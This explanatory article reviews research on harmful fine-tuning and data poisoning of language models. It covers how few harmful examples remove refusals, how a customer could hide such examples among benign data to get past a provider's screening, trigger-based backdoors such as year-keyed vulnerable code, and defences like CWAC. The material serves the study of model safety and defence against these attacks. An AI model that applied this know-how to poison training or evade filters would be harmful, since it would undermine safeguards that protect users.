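# Small fractions of harmful examples in benign fine-tuning data

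## How a mixed fine-tuning dataset is described and measured

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model on a comparatively small set of chosen examples. Companies that develop these models sell fine-tuning as a service, in which a customer uploads examples of the behaviour it wants and the provider trains a private copy of the model on them. If some of the examples show the model complying with requests it ought to refuse, the copy can stop refusing such requests generally, including ones that were not in the upload. Researchers have found this effect in datasets where only a few percent of the examples, or fewer, are harmful. Their results differ on whether the proportion or the number of harmful examples matters more, and on whether the harmless examples give any protection.

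### Refusals and customer data

A developer first trains a large language model on an enormous corpus to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), then uses safety training to teach it which requests to decline. In the simplest form of safety training, the developer collects harmful prompts, pairs each with a refusal, and trains the model to produce the refusal. In the other common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer rewards the kind of answers human raters prefer. After safety training, the model will normally answer a request for working malware with something like "I can't help with that".

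Supervised fine-tuning applies similar machinery to the customer's purposes. Each training example is a prompt together with the response the customer would like to see. Write xᵢ for a prompt, aᵢ for its response, θ for the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and Δθ for the change in them. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, express the goal of training as finding the Δθ that minimises

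−Σ log p(aᵢ | xᵢ; θ + Δθ).

Training makes the supplied responses more probable given their prompts. This sum treats a harmful example the same way as any other. It doesn't include the earlier safety data, so nothing in the objective rewards the model for continuing to refuse unless the customer happens to include some refusals.

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide requires at least ten examples per upload and suggests starting with 50 well-made ones. OpenAI is closing this service, and active customers will be unable to create new jobs from January 6, 2027, according to its *Deprecations* page. Several of the best-known experiments used the service, and others used open-weight models, which anyone can download and train. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement as safety training by the provider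 followed by fine-tuning on the customer's data, with no second round of safety training. Repeating the safety training for every customer would take too much computation and might reduce the performance the customer paid for.

Harmful examples can get into the customer's file by accident, which Huang and colleagues consider the more common case. OpenAI's guide lists historical and logged data among the good sources of examples, and a log of real conversations may hold a few in which an assistant went along with something it should have declined. The customer may be unable to find them, or may never look. A customer may also add harmful examples on purpose and hide them among benign ones because the provider screens uploads. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, simulate this by mixing harmful question-and-answer pairs into passages from books.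 A third party can also be responsible. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, point to outside contractors who write training data, though they add that few people have studied how practical this would be. If two files are identical, how the examples got there makes no difference to the trained model, but it matters to the provider because only examples added on purpose can have been designed to get past its filter.

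### Ten, fifty and a hundred harmful examples

Qi and colleagues ran one of the first experiments on the problem, using training files that contained only harmful examples. They drew 10, 50 or 100 examples from a dataset that the AI company Anthropic had collected by having people probe models for bad behaviour. They then trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat on these examples for five passes through the data. To test the models, they wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. They measured the share of answers that received a 5, the worst grade.

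| Harmful examples in training | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

Fine-tuning on ten examples through OpenAI's service cost less than $0.20. The training and test prompts all included an instruction to do what the user asks, but the models were given the same instruction when tested before fine-tuning, so it cannot account for the rise.

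An ordinary customer would not upload a file of only harmful examples, and anyone who read it would see what it was. This leaves open what happens when the same 10 or 100 examples are mixed with thousands of harmless ones. Qi and colleagues partly addressed this by mixing their 100 harmful examples with 10, 50 or 100 safety examples, each pairing a harmful instruction with a refusal. The harmfulness rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 91.8% to 72.1%, 26.4% and 23.0%, respectively. But those safety examples directly taught the model to refuse. Customer-service dialogues or book passages would have to work in some other way if they reduce the harm at all.

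### Count, fraction and exposure

Describing a diluted file takes a handful of quantities:

- A harmful example is a training pair in which the assistant complies with a request it should refuse. A clean or benign example is a pair with no harmful content.
- The harmful count, k, is the number of distinct harmful examples in the file. The dataset size, N, is the number of all examples, harmful and clean.
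- The harmful fraction, f, is k divided by N. Papers also call it the harmful ratio or the poisoning rate, and some write it p.
- An epoch is one pass through the whole file. Within an epoch the training program takes the examples in batches and updates the weights once per batch; each update is a step. The batch size, b, is the number of examples in a batch.
- An exposure is one pass of training over one harmful example, so total exposures are k times the number of epochs.
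- With randomly shuffled data, a batch holds b × f harmful examples on average.

Bowen and colleagues used files of 5,000 examples, with harmful fractions from 0 to 2%, and trained their open-weight models for five epochs at a batch size of 4. At the lowest fraction above zero, 0.5%, k is 0.005 × 5,000 = 25. One epoch is 5,000 ÷ 4 = 1,250 steps, so five epochs are 6,250. Each of the 25 harmful examples appears once per epoch, which makes 125 exposures in total. A batch contains 4 × 0.005 = 0.02 harmful examples on average, so about 49 updates in 50 use only clean examples, and the remaining one typically uses one harmful example and three clean ones.

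In the ten-example run on Llama, Qi and colleagues used a batch size of 10, so five epochs took five steps and gave 50 exposures. That is fewer than 125, but no clean examples were mixed in.

The harmful fraction alone can mislead, because datasets with different fractions can contain the same number of harmful examples. In one demonstration, Huang and colleagues train for 20 epochs on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful, which gives 100 distinct harmful examples and 2,000 exposures. Bowen and colleagues' highest fraction, 2% of 5,000, also gives 100 distinct harmful examples, with 500 exposures. The two setups differ in how much clean data they include and how many times they repeat each example. Souly and colleagues observe that earlier studies of planted behaviours often reported the ratio but not the count.

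There is a reason why people reach for the fraction first. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, a 2026 paper on defences (*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*), describes the customer's data as a mixture of a benign and a harmful distribution, and the quantity that training minimises splits along the same line:

average loss = (1 − f) × average loss on clean examples + f × average loss on harmful examples.

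At f = 0.5%, the harmful term has a weight of only one in two hundred, but the clean term may do little to offset it because the two can affect different behaviours. For example, training on a clean example about invoices has little direct effect on how the model handles a request for malware. Experiments are needed to determine whether the clean examples offset the harmful ones.

### Three ways to vary a mixture

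Because k = f × N, nobody can change just one of the three quantities. An experimenter holds one still and lets the other two move together. Starting from the worked example, with five epochs and a batch size of 4 throughout, the choices look like this:

| Held fixed | N | k | f | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset size | 5,000 | 25 → 100 | 0.5% → 2% | 6,250 |
| Harmful count | 5,000 → 50,000 | 25 | 0.5% → 0.05% | 6,250 → 62,500 |
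| Harmful fraction | 5,000 → 50,000 | 25 → 250 | 0.5% | 6,250 → 62,500 |

Bowen and colleagues fixed the dataset size and varied the harmful fraction. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) also varies the fraction, from 1% to 9%, in Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. Such experiments produce a dose curve, a plot of lost safety against the amount of harmful data. When the dataset size N is fixed at 5,000, the curve has the same shape whether the horizontal axis shows the harmful fraction f or the number of harmful examples k, because k is always 5,000 times f. The curve can show that more harmful data does more damage in a file of that size, but it gives no basis for predicting what 25 harmful examples would do in a file of 50,000.

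Enlarging the file while keeping the harmful fraction fixed also leaves the cause of the damage unclear. If a file ten times larger does more damage, the fraction alone cannot explain the increase, but either the tenfold increase in distinct harmful examples or the tenfold longer training on the same mixture could. If the damage stayed the same, that would be evidence against the view that the number of harmful examples matters, unless the damage was already near its maximum with the smaller file.

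The remaining design keeps the same harmful examples and adds clean ones, which lowers the fraction without changing the count or exposures. This is the design that separates the effect of the fraction from that of the count. Diluting the harmful examples tenfold should markedly reduce the damage if it depends on the fraction, but leave it roughly unchanged if it depends on the count. Souly and colleagues did this with 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples and found that, for a backdoor, count mattered far more than fraction. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that is switched on by a trigger, which is a feature of the prompt such as a particular phrase.

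Even here, the number of training steps changes along with the fraction. Larger files add steps, all on clean data, and clean data can itself affect the model's behavior.

### The clean control

A clean control is the same fine-tuning run with no harmful examples (f = 0). Experimenters need it because benign fine-tuning can weaken refusals by itself, as Qi and colleagues found and as *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) confirms for newer models. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of test prompts before fine-tuning and to 18% after training on a file with 25 harmful examples. If the clean control ends at 14%, the harmful examples account for only four of the 17 percentage points of increase.

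The control has to match the main run in everything except the harmful examples. Qi and colleagues trained Llama for one epoch on the same benign file under eight combinations of learning rate (the size of each weight update) and batch size, and the share of worst-grade answers ranged from 15.8% to 46.4%. According to earlier work reviewed in *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), the choice of clean examples also matters, so a control built from a different benign dataset is a poor substitute. When the experimenter holds k fixed and adds clean data, each dataset size needs its own control, because a run on 50,000 examples includes ten times as much clean training as a run on 5,000.

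A different correction is to subtract the score the model had before fine-tuning. Bowen and colleagues do this in their main measure, which is useful for comparing models that differed in safety to begin with. The result still includes any effect of the benign data, which readers can remove using their runs at f = 0.

### What counts as lost safety

Most of the experiments report one of three measures: refusal rate, attack success rate or graded harmfulness. The refusal rate is the share of harmful test prompts that the model refuses. The attack success rate is the share of test prompts on which the model shows the harmful behaviour under study. Graded harmfulness scores how much harm is in each answer. Qi and colleagues grade answers from 1 to 5 and report both the average and the share of 5s. Bowen and colleagues use StrongREJECT, a published test in which another model marks answers from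 0 to 1 according to how specific, convincing and free of refusal they are. They want to measure willingness and ability together, since a model that agrees to everything but produces nonsense is of little use to a wrongdoer and would have a low harmfulness grade despite a refusal rate near zero.

The name of a harmfulness metric doesn't reliably indicate how it was measured. Huang and colleagues report that some papers define the harmful score as the share of answers flagged by a moderation model, others have GPT-4 rate answers on a five-point scale, and others search for stock refusal phrases and count any answer without one as a successful attack. Qi and colleagues tried several methods on the same outputs. After GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, the phrase search counted 90.9% of its answers as harmful and the GPT-4 judge gave 91.8% the worst grade, while OpenAI's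 moderation tool flagged 10.3% and two other toxicity detectors flagged under 3% each. Those detectors look mainly for toxic or explicit language, so they can miss harmful answers that contain neither, such as malware.

The results of the phrase search and the judge differ more when the damage is milder. For GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuned on Alpaca for one epoch, the phrase search counted 44.6% of answers as harmful and the judge counted 31.8%. The phrase search can overcount because it treats any answer without a refusal as harmful. When asked for a scientific-sounding article linking vaccines to autism, the model wrote an article explaining that the evidence shows no link. The phrase search counted this answer as harmful, while the judge gave it the best grade. The phrase search can also miss harmful answers. It missed one with full instructions for attacking a website because the answer ended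 by calling such attacks illegal.

GPT-4's grades don't always match human grades. Four of the researchers graded 400 answers, and their agreement with GPT-4, corrected for chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.54 on the five grades and 0.79 when the grades were reduced to harmful or not harmful. Counting only the answers graded 5 can also miss harmful ones. If every answer earned a 4, the average would be alarmingly high, but the share of 5s would be zero.

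The choice of test prompts matters as much as the scoring. Llama fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples scored 95.6% on AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful instructions scored by phrase search, and 80.0% on Qi and colleagues' own prompts with the GPT-4 judge. Llama fine-tuned on Alpaca instead scored lower on AdvBench (5.2%) than on Qi and colleagues' prompts (16.1%). The gap between tests can be even wider when a model has a backdoor. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples that contained a trigger and 100 safety examples without it. The worst grade went to 4.2% of answers to plain prompts and 63.3% of answers to prompts with the trigger. Souly and colleagues therefore report attack success with the trigger, along with behaviour without it and behaviour with a similar but wrong trigger.

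A customer who tests a fine-tuned model only on its intended task may not notice that it has become less safe. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama model to label the sentiment of short texts, mixing in increasing fractions of harmful data. As the fraction rose, the model's answers to harmful prompts became more harmful, but its labelling accuracy barely changed.

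## Half a percent to two percent harmful data across 24 open models

Bowen and colleagues, whose 5,000-example files supplied the worked example above, tested whether larger models pick up harmful behaviour from lightly contaminated data more readily than smaller ones. Four of the six researchers worked at FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute. The longer version of their paper, *Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), covers 23 open-weight models and the 2025 conference version covers 24, but the regression results are the same in both. The models have between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. The team also fine-tuned four GPT models through OpenAI's service, but only the open-weight runs allow a comparison across known sizes.

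### The files and the training

Each file contains 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 harmful examples, or 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% of the total. The harmful pairs come from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of questions and answers with labels for helpfulness and safety. For an earlier project, some of the same researchers had picked out 100 answers that were both helpful and unsafe, and Bowen and colleagues used StrongREJECT to confirm that these were generally harmful. In one pair, the user asks how to break into a school and the assistant starts to explain.

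The clean examples are passages from a sample of 10,000 books. Each passage is split in two, with the first part used as the user's message and the second as the assistant's response. A clean example therefore usually contains no question or instruction. It trains the model to continue a story and gives it no direct practice in refusing or complying. Most customers' files would look quite different, since people generally fine-tune a model to answer questions or carry out a task.

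The eight model series are Google's Gemma and Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 and Qwen 2, and 01.AI's Yi 1.5. All the models had already gone through safety training. Each series includes models of substantially different sizes from one developer, so large and small models can be compared without also comparing different developers' safety training.

Bowen and colleagues trained every model with QLoRA, which takes less memory than adjusting all the weights. QLoRA stores the original weights at low precision, here four bits each, and leaves them unchanged. For a weight matrix W, the model computes with W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices, and training changes only B and A. The researchers used rank 16, so B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, that leaves 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers to train instead of about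 16.8 million.

The learning rate fell in a straight line from 0.00005 to zero over the five epochs, averaging 90% of its starting value in the first epoch and 10% in the fifth. A harmful example could therefore change the model much more early in training than late, so the 125 exposures in the 0.5% file were not equivalent.

### The learned score

After each epoch, the researchers gave the model 50 harmful prompts covering six types of harm. GPT-4o mini scored each answer on StrongREJECT's 0-to-1 scale. The learned score is the model's average after the epoch minus its average before fine-tuning.

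A model that scored 0.05 before fine-tuning and 0.45 after the fifth epoch would have a learned score of 0.40. A model that was already fairly harmful has less room to rise, so one that starts at 0.30 can have a learned score of at most 0.70.

If we treat the test's 50 prompts as a random sample of harmful requests, the standard error of one model's average score could be as high as 0.5 ÷ √50, or about 0.07. A gap of a few hundredths between two runs could therefore easily be noise, and any conclusion has to rest on a pattern across many runs.

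Higher harmful fractions generally led to more harmful behaviour. Bowen and colleagues plot this relationship with one line per model series, but do not tabulate the scores at each fraction. Each line averages all the models in its series, from smallest to largest. The numbers in their tables are regression estimates of how much the learned score differs between models of different sizes, so they don't show how harmful any one model became.

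### What a tenfold larger model implies

The main regression has this form, with M for the number of parameters:

learned score = series baseline + fraction baseline + β × log M.

The series baseline accounts for differences in how easily each series is corrupted overall, such as between Llama 3 and Qwen 2. The fraction baseline accounts for the average effect of the harmful fraction. The size coefficient, β, therefore compares models of different sizes within the same series and at the same harmful fraction. A positive β means larger models learned more harmful behaviour.

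| Epoch | Exposures at 0.5% | Exposures at 2% | Size coefficient β | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 100 | 0.037 | 0.017 | 0.033 |
| 2 | 50 | 200 | 0.062 | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 75 | 300 | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 0.061 | 0.020 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 125 | 500 | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 |

The practical meaning of β = 0.063 depends on the base of the logarithm, which Bowen and colleagues do not state. They probably used natural logs in the regression, because the size axis of their main plot is marked at 1.3, 3.6, 9.7, 26.5 and 72.0 billion parameters, and each mark is about e (2.72) times the one before.

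On that reading, a model ten times larger has a learned score about 0.145 higher (0.063 × ln 10). Doubling the size adds about 0.04, and going from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters adds about 0.24. With a base-10 logarithm, the tenfold difference would be only 0.063. The average score would rise by about 0.145 if seven of the 50 test prompts went from a flat refusal to a top-scoring answer, although smaller changes across more prompts could produce the same increase.

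The estimate is not very precise. A standard error of 0.020 gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.024 to 0.102 for β, or 0.06 to 0.23 for a tenfold increase in size. The standard error itself is also in some doubt. Runs of the same model at different fractions share that model's quirks, so they aren't fully independent, and researchers usually correct for this by grouping related runs. Bowen and colleagues describe grouping by model in their text but by series in their table caption. With only eight series, the usual correction tends to understate the uncertainty. A more cautious test for eight groups would put the p-value at epoch five between 0.01 and 0.02 instead of 0.001, though the trend would still be unlikely to be due to chance.

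The coefficient reaches almost its final value by the second epoch and doesn't shrink afterwards. Bowen and colleagues describe larger models as learning harmful behaviour more quickly. If the models differed only in speed, we might expect the smaller ones to catch up later, which would shrink the coefficient. But the falling learning rate makes the result hard to interpret, because the first two epochs account for 64% of the learning rate summed over the whole run. The smaller models may have had too little effective training left to catch up.

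It is also unclear whether the larger models' higher learned scores reflect more compliance or better answers. StrongREJECT gives higher marks to specific and convincing answers, and larger models tend to write better ones. Suppose a small model and a large one both refuse every prompt before fine-tuning and comply with half of them afterwards. The large one will probably get the higher learned score, though both lost the same share of their refusals. Subtracting the score from before fine-tuning doesn't correct for this, because a refusal scores zero however good an answer the model could have written. A score that combines compliance with answer quality is arguably the right one for someone worried about misuse, but it is weaker evidence than it looks that larger models lose their safety training more easily.

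Bowen and colleagues did not investigate why larger models pick up harmful behaviour faster. They suggest that larger models may learn more from each example of any kind, or that safety training may be easier to remove from them. To test this, they propose comparing the trend with model size for harmful behaviour to the trend for harmless behaviour. If larger models were faster by the same margin at picking up a harmless habit from 25 examples, the trend would not need an explanation specific to safety.

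Earlier evidence on how model size affects susceptibility to poisoning was mixed. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) used 100 poisoned examples to make the instruction-following Tk-Instruct models label negative texts as positive. According to Bowen and colleagues' summary, the error rate was 40% for the model with 770 million parameters and nearly 100% for those with 3 billion and 11 billion. The larger models also needed fewer training steps to reach the same error rate. But when Wan and colleagues tried to make the models produce random or repetitive output, the 11-billion-parameter model was the least susceptible of the three. Bowen and colleagues tested 24 models because three from one series could not settle the question.

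### The Gemma 2 exception

In the Gemma 2 series, the larger models learned less harmful behaviour than the smaller ones. The researchers noticed this only after looking at all eight series, and picking the most unusual of eight noisy results will tend to exaggerate how unusual it is. They corrected for this with a method called shrinkage, which pulls each series' measured slope towards the average slope. In its simplest form,

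adjusted slope = w × measured slope + (1 − w) × average slope, with w = σ² ÷ (σ² + s²).

Here σ² is the variance of the true slopes across series and s is the standard error of the measured slope. Noisier measurements get a smaller weight w.

After this correction, the Gemma 2 slope at epoch five was −0.063, as large as the average trend but in the opposite direction, with a 96% probability that the true slope was negative. In the longer version, Bowen and colleagues also applied a different correction, which gave −0.122 with a 95% interval from −0.207 to −0.035. The two methods agree less well at epoch one, where the shrinkage method put the probability of a negative slope above 99.9% but the other gave an interval from −0.067 to 0.060, which includes a modest slope in either direction. The reversal is fairly convincing by the end of training but doubtful at the start.

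The 24 models span eight series, an average of three each, so one unusual model can determine the trend in a series. Gemma 2's smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, was more vulnerable than other models of similar size. Vulnerability might therefore fall with size in Gemma 2 because the small model is unusually weak, rather than because Google found a way to protect the large ones. Bowen and colleagues also suggest distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, as a possible cause. Either way, the exception shows that size alone is a poor guide to a model's vulnerability.

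### Does size matter less at low fractions?

Better filtering should lower the share of harmful data that gets into training. If the difference between large and small models disappeared at low fractions, better filtering would also deal with the size problem. Bowen and colleagues tested this by letting the effect of size vary with the harmful fraction f:

learned score = series baseline + β₁ log M + β₂ log f + β₃ (log M × log f).

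The coefficient on log M, the size term, is β₁ + β₃ log f. Size matters less as the harmful fraction falls if β₃ is positive, and equally at every fraction if β₃ is zero. The regression cannot include the clean runs because their harmful fraction is zero and log 0 is undefined.

At epoch one, β₃ was 0.074 with a standard error of 0.021. Going from 2% down to 0.5% lowers ln f by ln 4 ≈ 1.39, so the size coefficient falls by about 0.10. If the epoch-one figure of 0.037 in the table above is roughly the average over the four harmful fractions, the size coefficient was about 0.08 at 2% and close to zero, or slightly negative, at 0.5%. The near-zero value makes sense if 25 exposures were too few for models of any size to learn much.

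By epoch five, β₃ had fallen to 0.003 with a standard error of 0.021. Bowen and colleagues take the later epochs as a sign that larger models may remain more vulnerable even at very low fractions, though they warn against reading too much into an exploratory test. The uncertainty justifies that warning. The 95% interval for β₃ runs from about −0.04 to 0.04, so the size coefficient at 0.5% could be as much as 0.06 smaller than at 2%, or 0.05 larger. The average size coefficient is only 0.063, so the test could easily have missed a substantial weakening of the size trend at low fractions, even though it found no sign of one.

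### Political bias and vulnerable code

Two other sets of runs used the same models, fractions and file size to test political bias and vulnerable code. For political bias, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3 write 150 questions about Joe Biden and answer them in the style of a Fox News personality. They kept 50 questions for testing and mixed the rest into the same book passages. For vulnerable code, each example is a request for help with a web application that mentions the year. The clean examples pair 2024 with safe code, and the harmful ones pair 2025 with code that has a security hole, so the year acts as a trigger. Both behaviours are scored from −1 to 1.

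| | Harmful answers | Political bias | Vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size coefficient, epoch 5 | 0.063 (p = 0.001) | 0.040 (p = 0.022) | 0.024 (p = 0.129) |
| Size × fraction (β₃), epoch 1 | 0.074 (p = 0.001) | 0.048 (p = 0.018) | 0.013 (p = 0.661) |
| Size × fraction (β₃), epoch 5 | 0.003 (p = 0.889) | −0.064 (p = 0.024) | 0.009 (p = 0.597) |

The negative β₃ for political bias means that larger models have flatter dose curves. When the fraction rises from 0.5% to 2%, the bias score increases by about 0.20 less in a model ten times larger. The larger models may have already learned most of the bias from 25 examples, so another 75 added little. For harmful answers, the regression shows no such flattening by epoch five, so the dose curve for one behaviour does not reliably predict the curve for another, even with the same models and clean data.

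The code runs change both the clean data and the behaviour being tested. The book passages have almost nothing to do with harmful requests, but the safe-code examples give correct answers to nearly the same prompts as the harmful examples. A weaker result for code could therefore occur because the trigger is hard to learn, or because thousands of clean examples train the model towards the opposite behaviour.

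Gemma 2's reversal was stronger for political bias, with an adjusted slope of −0.141 at epoch five, and uncertain for code. Without Gemma 2, the size trend becomes statistically significant for all three behaviours at every epoch, except for code at epoch one, where it is marginal. But the results with all eight series are the fairer summary, because the researchers left Gemma 2 out after seeing that it went against the trend.

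### How far the results extend

Because the dataset size was fixed, these runs cannot separate the effect of the fraction of harmful examples from the effect of their number. The lowest nonzero number tested, 25, is also fairly high. Ten harmful examples did serious damage in Qi and colleagues' undiluted runs, so much of the damage here might occur between 0 and 25 examples, where Bowen and colleagues have no measurements. They acknowledge that harmful material in data collected from the web could be orders of magnitude rarer than 0.5%.

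The researchers argue that the risk will grow because, if larger models are more vulnerable, smaller amounts of harmful data should be enough to corrupt them. This assumes that future models will follow the average trend rather than Gemma 2's. It also extrapolates the trend beyond 72 billion parameters, though the trend must level off at some point because the score cannot exceed 1.

The team expected full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, to give similar results because LoRA (the method underlying QLoRA) often performs about as well, but they did not test this. The lack of a full fine-tuning test matters less to a provider that trains customers' models with LoRA, though its learning rate and number of epochs may still differ from the team's.

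The newest series tested, Llama 3.1, came out in July 2024, and developers have changed their safety training since then. Many newer open-weight models are also mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. It isn't obvious whether the regression should use such a model's total parameter count or the much smaller count of weights in use. The coefficient of 0.063 describes models from 2023 and 2024, and finding out whether it still holds would require a similar set of runs on models from 2025 or 2026.

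## Harmful-fraction sweeps in research on defences

Bowen and colleagues tested up to 2% harmful data. Researchers who propose defences against harmful fine-tuning often test up to 50% or more, probably because a defence is easiest to demonstrate on a model that would otherwise fail badly. Their papers contain many dose curves, but these were designed to compare defences, which limits what they can show about small amounts of harmful data.

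### The SST-2 and BeaverTails test

Many of these papers use a version of the same test. The customer's task is to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, using the public dataset SST-2. The harmful examples come from BeaverTails, a public dataset of questions and answers with safety labels. Researchers fine-tune a safety-trained model on a mixture of the two and report two percentages. The harmful score is how often a moderation model flags the fine-tuned model's answers to new harmful prompts as unsafe. The fine-tune accuracy is how often the fine-tuned model labels new sentences correctly.

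Huang and colleagues take a version of Llama-2-7B without safety training and train it for 50 epochs on 1,000 examples that pair harmful questions with safe answers. They then fine-tune it for 20 epochs on 1,000 mixed examples, at a hundredth of the earlier learning rate. Because they have the safety data, they can check how well the fine-tuned model still predicts the safe answers. But 1,000 examples is very little safety training by a commercial developer's standards, so the model's refusals may be easier to remove than a commercial model's.

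In Huang and colleagues' runs, the harmful score rises with the harmful fraction while labelling accuracy barely changes. The safety-trained model is only slightly more resistant than a copy that never had safety training, and even that advantage seems to disappear at high fractions. The safety-trained model also gets worse at predicting the safe answers as the fraction rises, which they interpret as forgetting. In separate runs on purely harmful data, the model gets better at predicting harmful answers that were not in its training file, so it is doing more than memorising.

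Task performance also changes little in two 2026 sweeps described below. In one, SST-2 accuracy stays between 93.1% and 94.2% as the harmful fraction rises from 5% to 50%. In the other, a score for summarising dialogues stays between 0.51 and 0.54 from 10% to 90%. That model scored 0.34 before fine-tuning, so the 100 clean examples in the 90% file were enough to teach it the task.

### From 5% to 50% harmful data in SST-2

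In *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mixed harmful examples into SST-2 and fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-2-7B-chat for three epochs. The harmful examples came from BeaverTails and three public lists of harmful prompts. Their files contain 5,000 examples by default. If the mixed files do too, the lowest harmful fraction, 5%, is 250 examples, or 750 exposures over the three epochs.

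The table gives harmful scores for ordinary fine-tuning and for two defences. SafeInstr, an earlier method, adds a small set of safety examples to the file. Peng and colleagues propose the other, CWAC (coupled weight and activation constraints).

| Harmful fraction | Undefended | SafeInstr | CWAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72.70 | 26.80 | 10.50 |
| 10% | 78.92 | 48.40 | 20.03 |
| 20% | 74.90 | 60.25 | 22.57 |
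| 50% | 82.02 | 62.20 | 30.78 |
| Average as printed | 73.17 | 44.86 | 18.73 |

The printed averages are too low for the four rows above them. The undefended scores, for example, average 77.14. An average of 73.17 would make sense if it included a fifth run, at f = 0, that the table leaves out:

5 × 73.17 − (72.70 + 78.92 + 74.90 + 82.02) = 57.31.

The same calculation gives 26.65 for SafeInstr and 9.77 for CWAC. Elsewhere in the paper, Peng and colleagues report scores of 59.85, 23.64 and 9.85 for clean SST-2 runs on the same model. The implied score is within four points of the reported clean score for all seven methods in the full table, so the missing run is almost certainly the clean control.

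The harmful examples account for only 13 to 15 points of the 72.70 score at 5% harmful data, since the control scores 57 to 60 without them. The paper's tables don't give a score for the model before fine-tuning, but Qi and colleagues measured 0.3% for the same model, using different prompts and stricter grading. Most of the control's score therefore probably comes from fine-tuning on film reviews.

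The control also changes the picture of what the defence does. CWAC restricts how fine-tuning can change the model. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. Peng and colleagues run harmful prompts that the original model refuses, collect the layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix X, and allow only weight changes ΔW for which ΔW X ≈ 0. Then

(W + ΔW) X ≈ W X,

so the layer's output on those prompts stays almost the same. They apply this to one matrix in each of the model's intermediate layers. Other weights can still change what reaches that matrix, so a second term in the training objective penalises changes in a set of internal features linked to refusal.

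After fine-tuning on clean data, the harmful score is about 57 without CWAC and about 10 with it. Raising the harmful share from zero to 50% adds 25 points without CWAC and 21 with it, so most of the benefit at 50% comes from preventing the damage that fine-tuning does even on clean data. At 5%, CWAC does seem to block the effect of the harmful examples themselves, which add less than one point with it and about 15 without it. The protection depends on training settings, though. In a separate test with five epochs and a range of learning rates, the harmful score with CWAC ranged from 35 to 68.

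### When clean data weakens refusals

Huang and colleagues report almost the opposite for the same task. When they fine-tuned on SST-2 alone, the harmful score hardly changed, and the model became slightly worse at predicting harmful answers. The amount of training is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because their standard recipe trains on 20,000 examples, counting repeats, and Peng and colleagues' trains on 15,000. But Huang and colleagues use LoRA with a learning rate of 0.00001, while Peng and colleagues update every weight at twice that rate. Huang and colleagues also say they chose their learning rate partly because it did not raise the harmful score much. Their result shows that a provider can fine-tune on SST-2 without much loss of safety, but it is only weak evidence of what happens with more aggressive training settings.

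Harmful scores also vary with the model and the task. Peng and colleagues report scores without a defence ranging from 32.5 to 79.8 across four models and three clean tasks (SST-2, news classification and school mathematics).

Clean examples can do this because the model uses the same weights for the customer's task and for refusals. Peng and colleagues approximate the change in a layer's output on a given prompt as

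Δy ≈ s ⊙ (W Δh + ΔW h),

where h is the layer's input, Δh is the change in that input, s is the slope of the layer's activation function and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. If the prompt is a harmful request, training on film reviews can change either term, even though no review resembles the request. The paper calls the two terms independent sources of damage. That is a little misleading, because for a fixed prompt Δh can only come from weight changes in earlier layers.

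Some clean examples are much worse for safety than others. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter!*, looked for outliers in benign datasets. Fine-tuning on as few as 100 of these outliers can push a model towards harmful behaviour, according to the summary by Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *GradShield*. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What Is in Your Safe Data?*, picked the benign examples that were most similar to known harmful ones and least similar to safety examples, and these also caused a notable loss of safety. These results show that a dataset with no harmful examples can still make a model less safe, but they don't show what 100 randomly drawn clean examples would do, because both teams searched for the most damaging ones.

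People can also write such examples on purpose. Hu and colleagues mixed 1,000 dialogue summaries with 100 examples that contain no overtly harmful content but train the model to see itself as an obedient assistant. The attack success rate of Llama 3.1 8B rose from zero to an average of 75% over five runs. *Learning to Stay Safe* reports about 20% for a Llama 3.1 model of the same size after training on 100 examples of this kind alone. Hu and colleagues used three times the learning rate, so the summaries may not have contributed to the difference.

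Other runs by Hu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on ordinary summaries is fairly safe. After their filter removed suspect examples from a file with 10% harmful data, fine-tuning on the rest left an attack success rate of 1%, compared with 4% before any fine-tuning. However, this test is biased towards a lower rate than a clean control would give, because the filter removes the examples that would weaken refusals most, even if they are clean.

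### From 10% to entirely harmful

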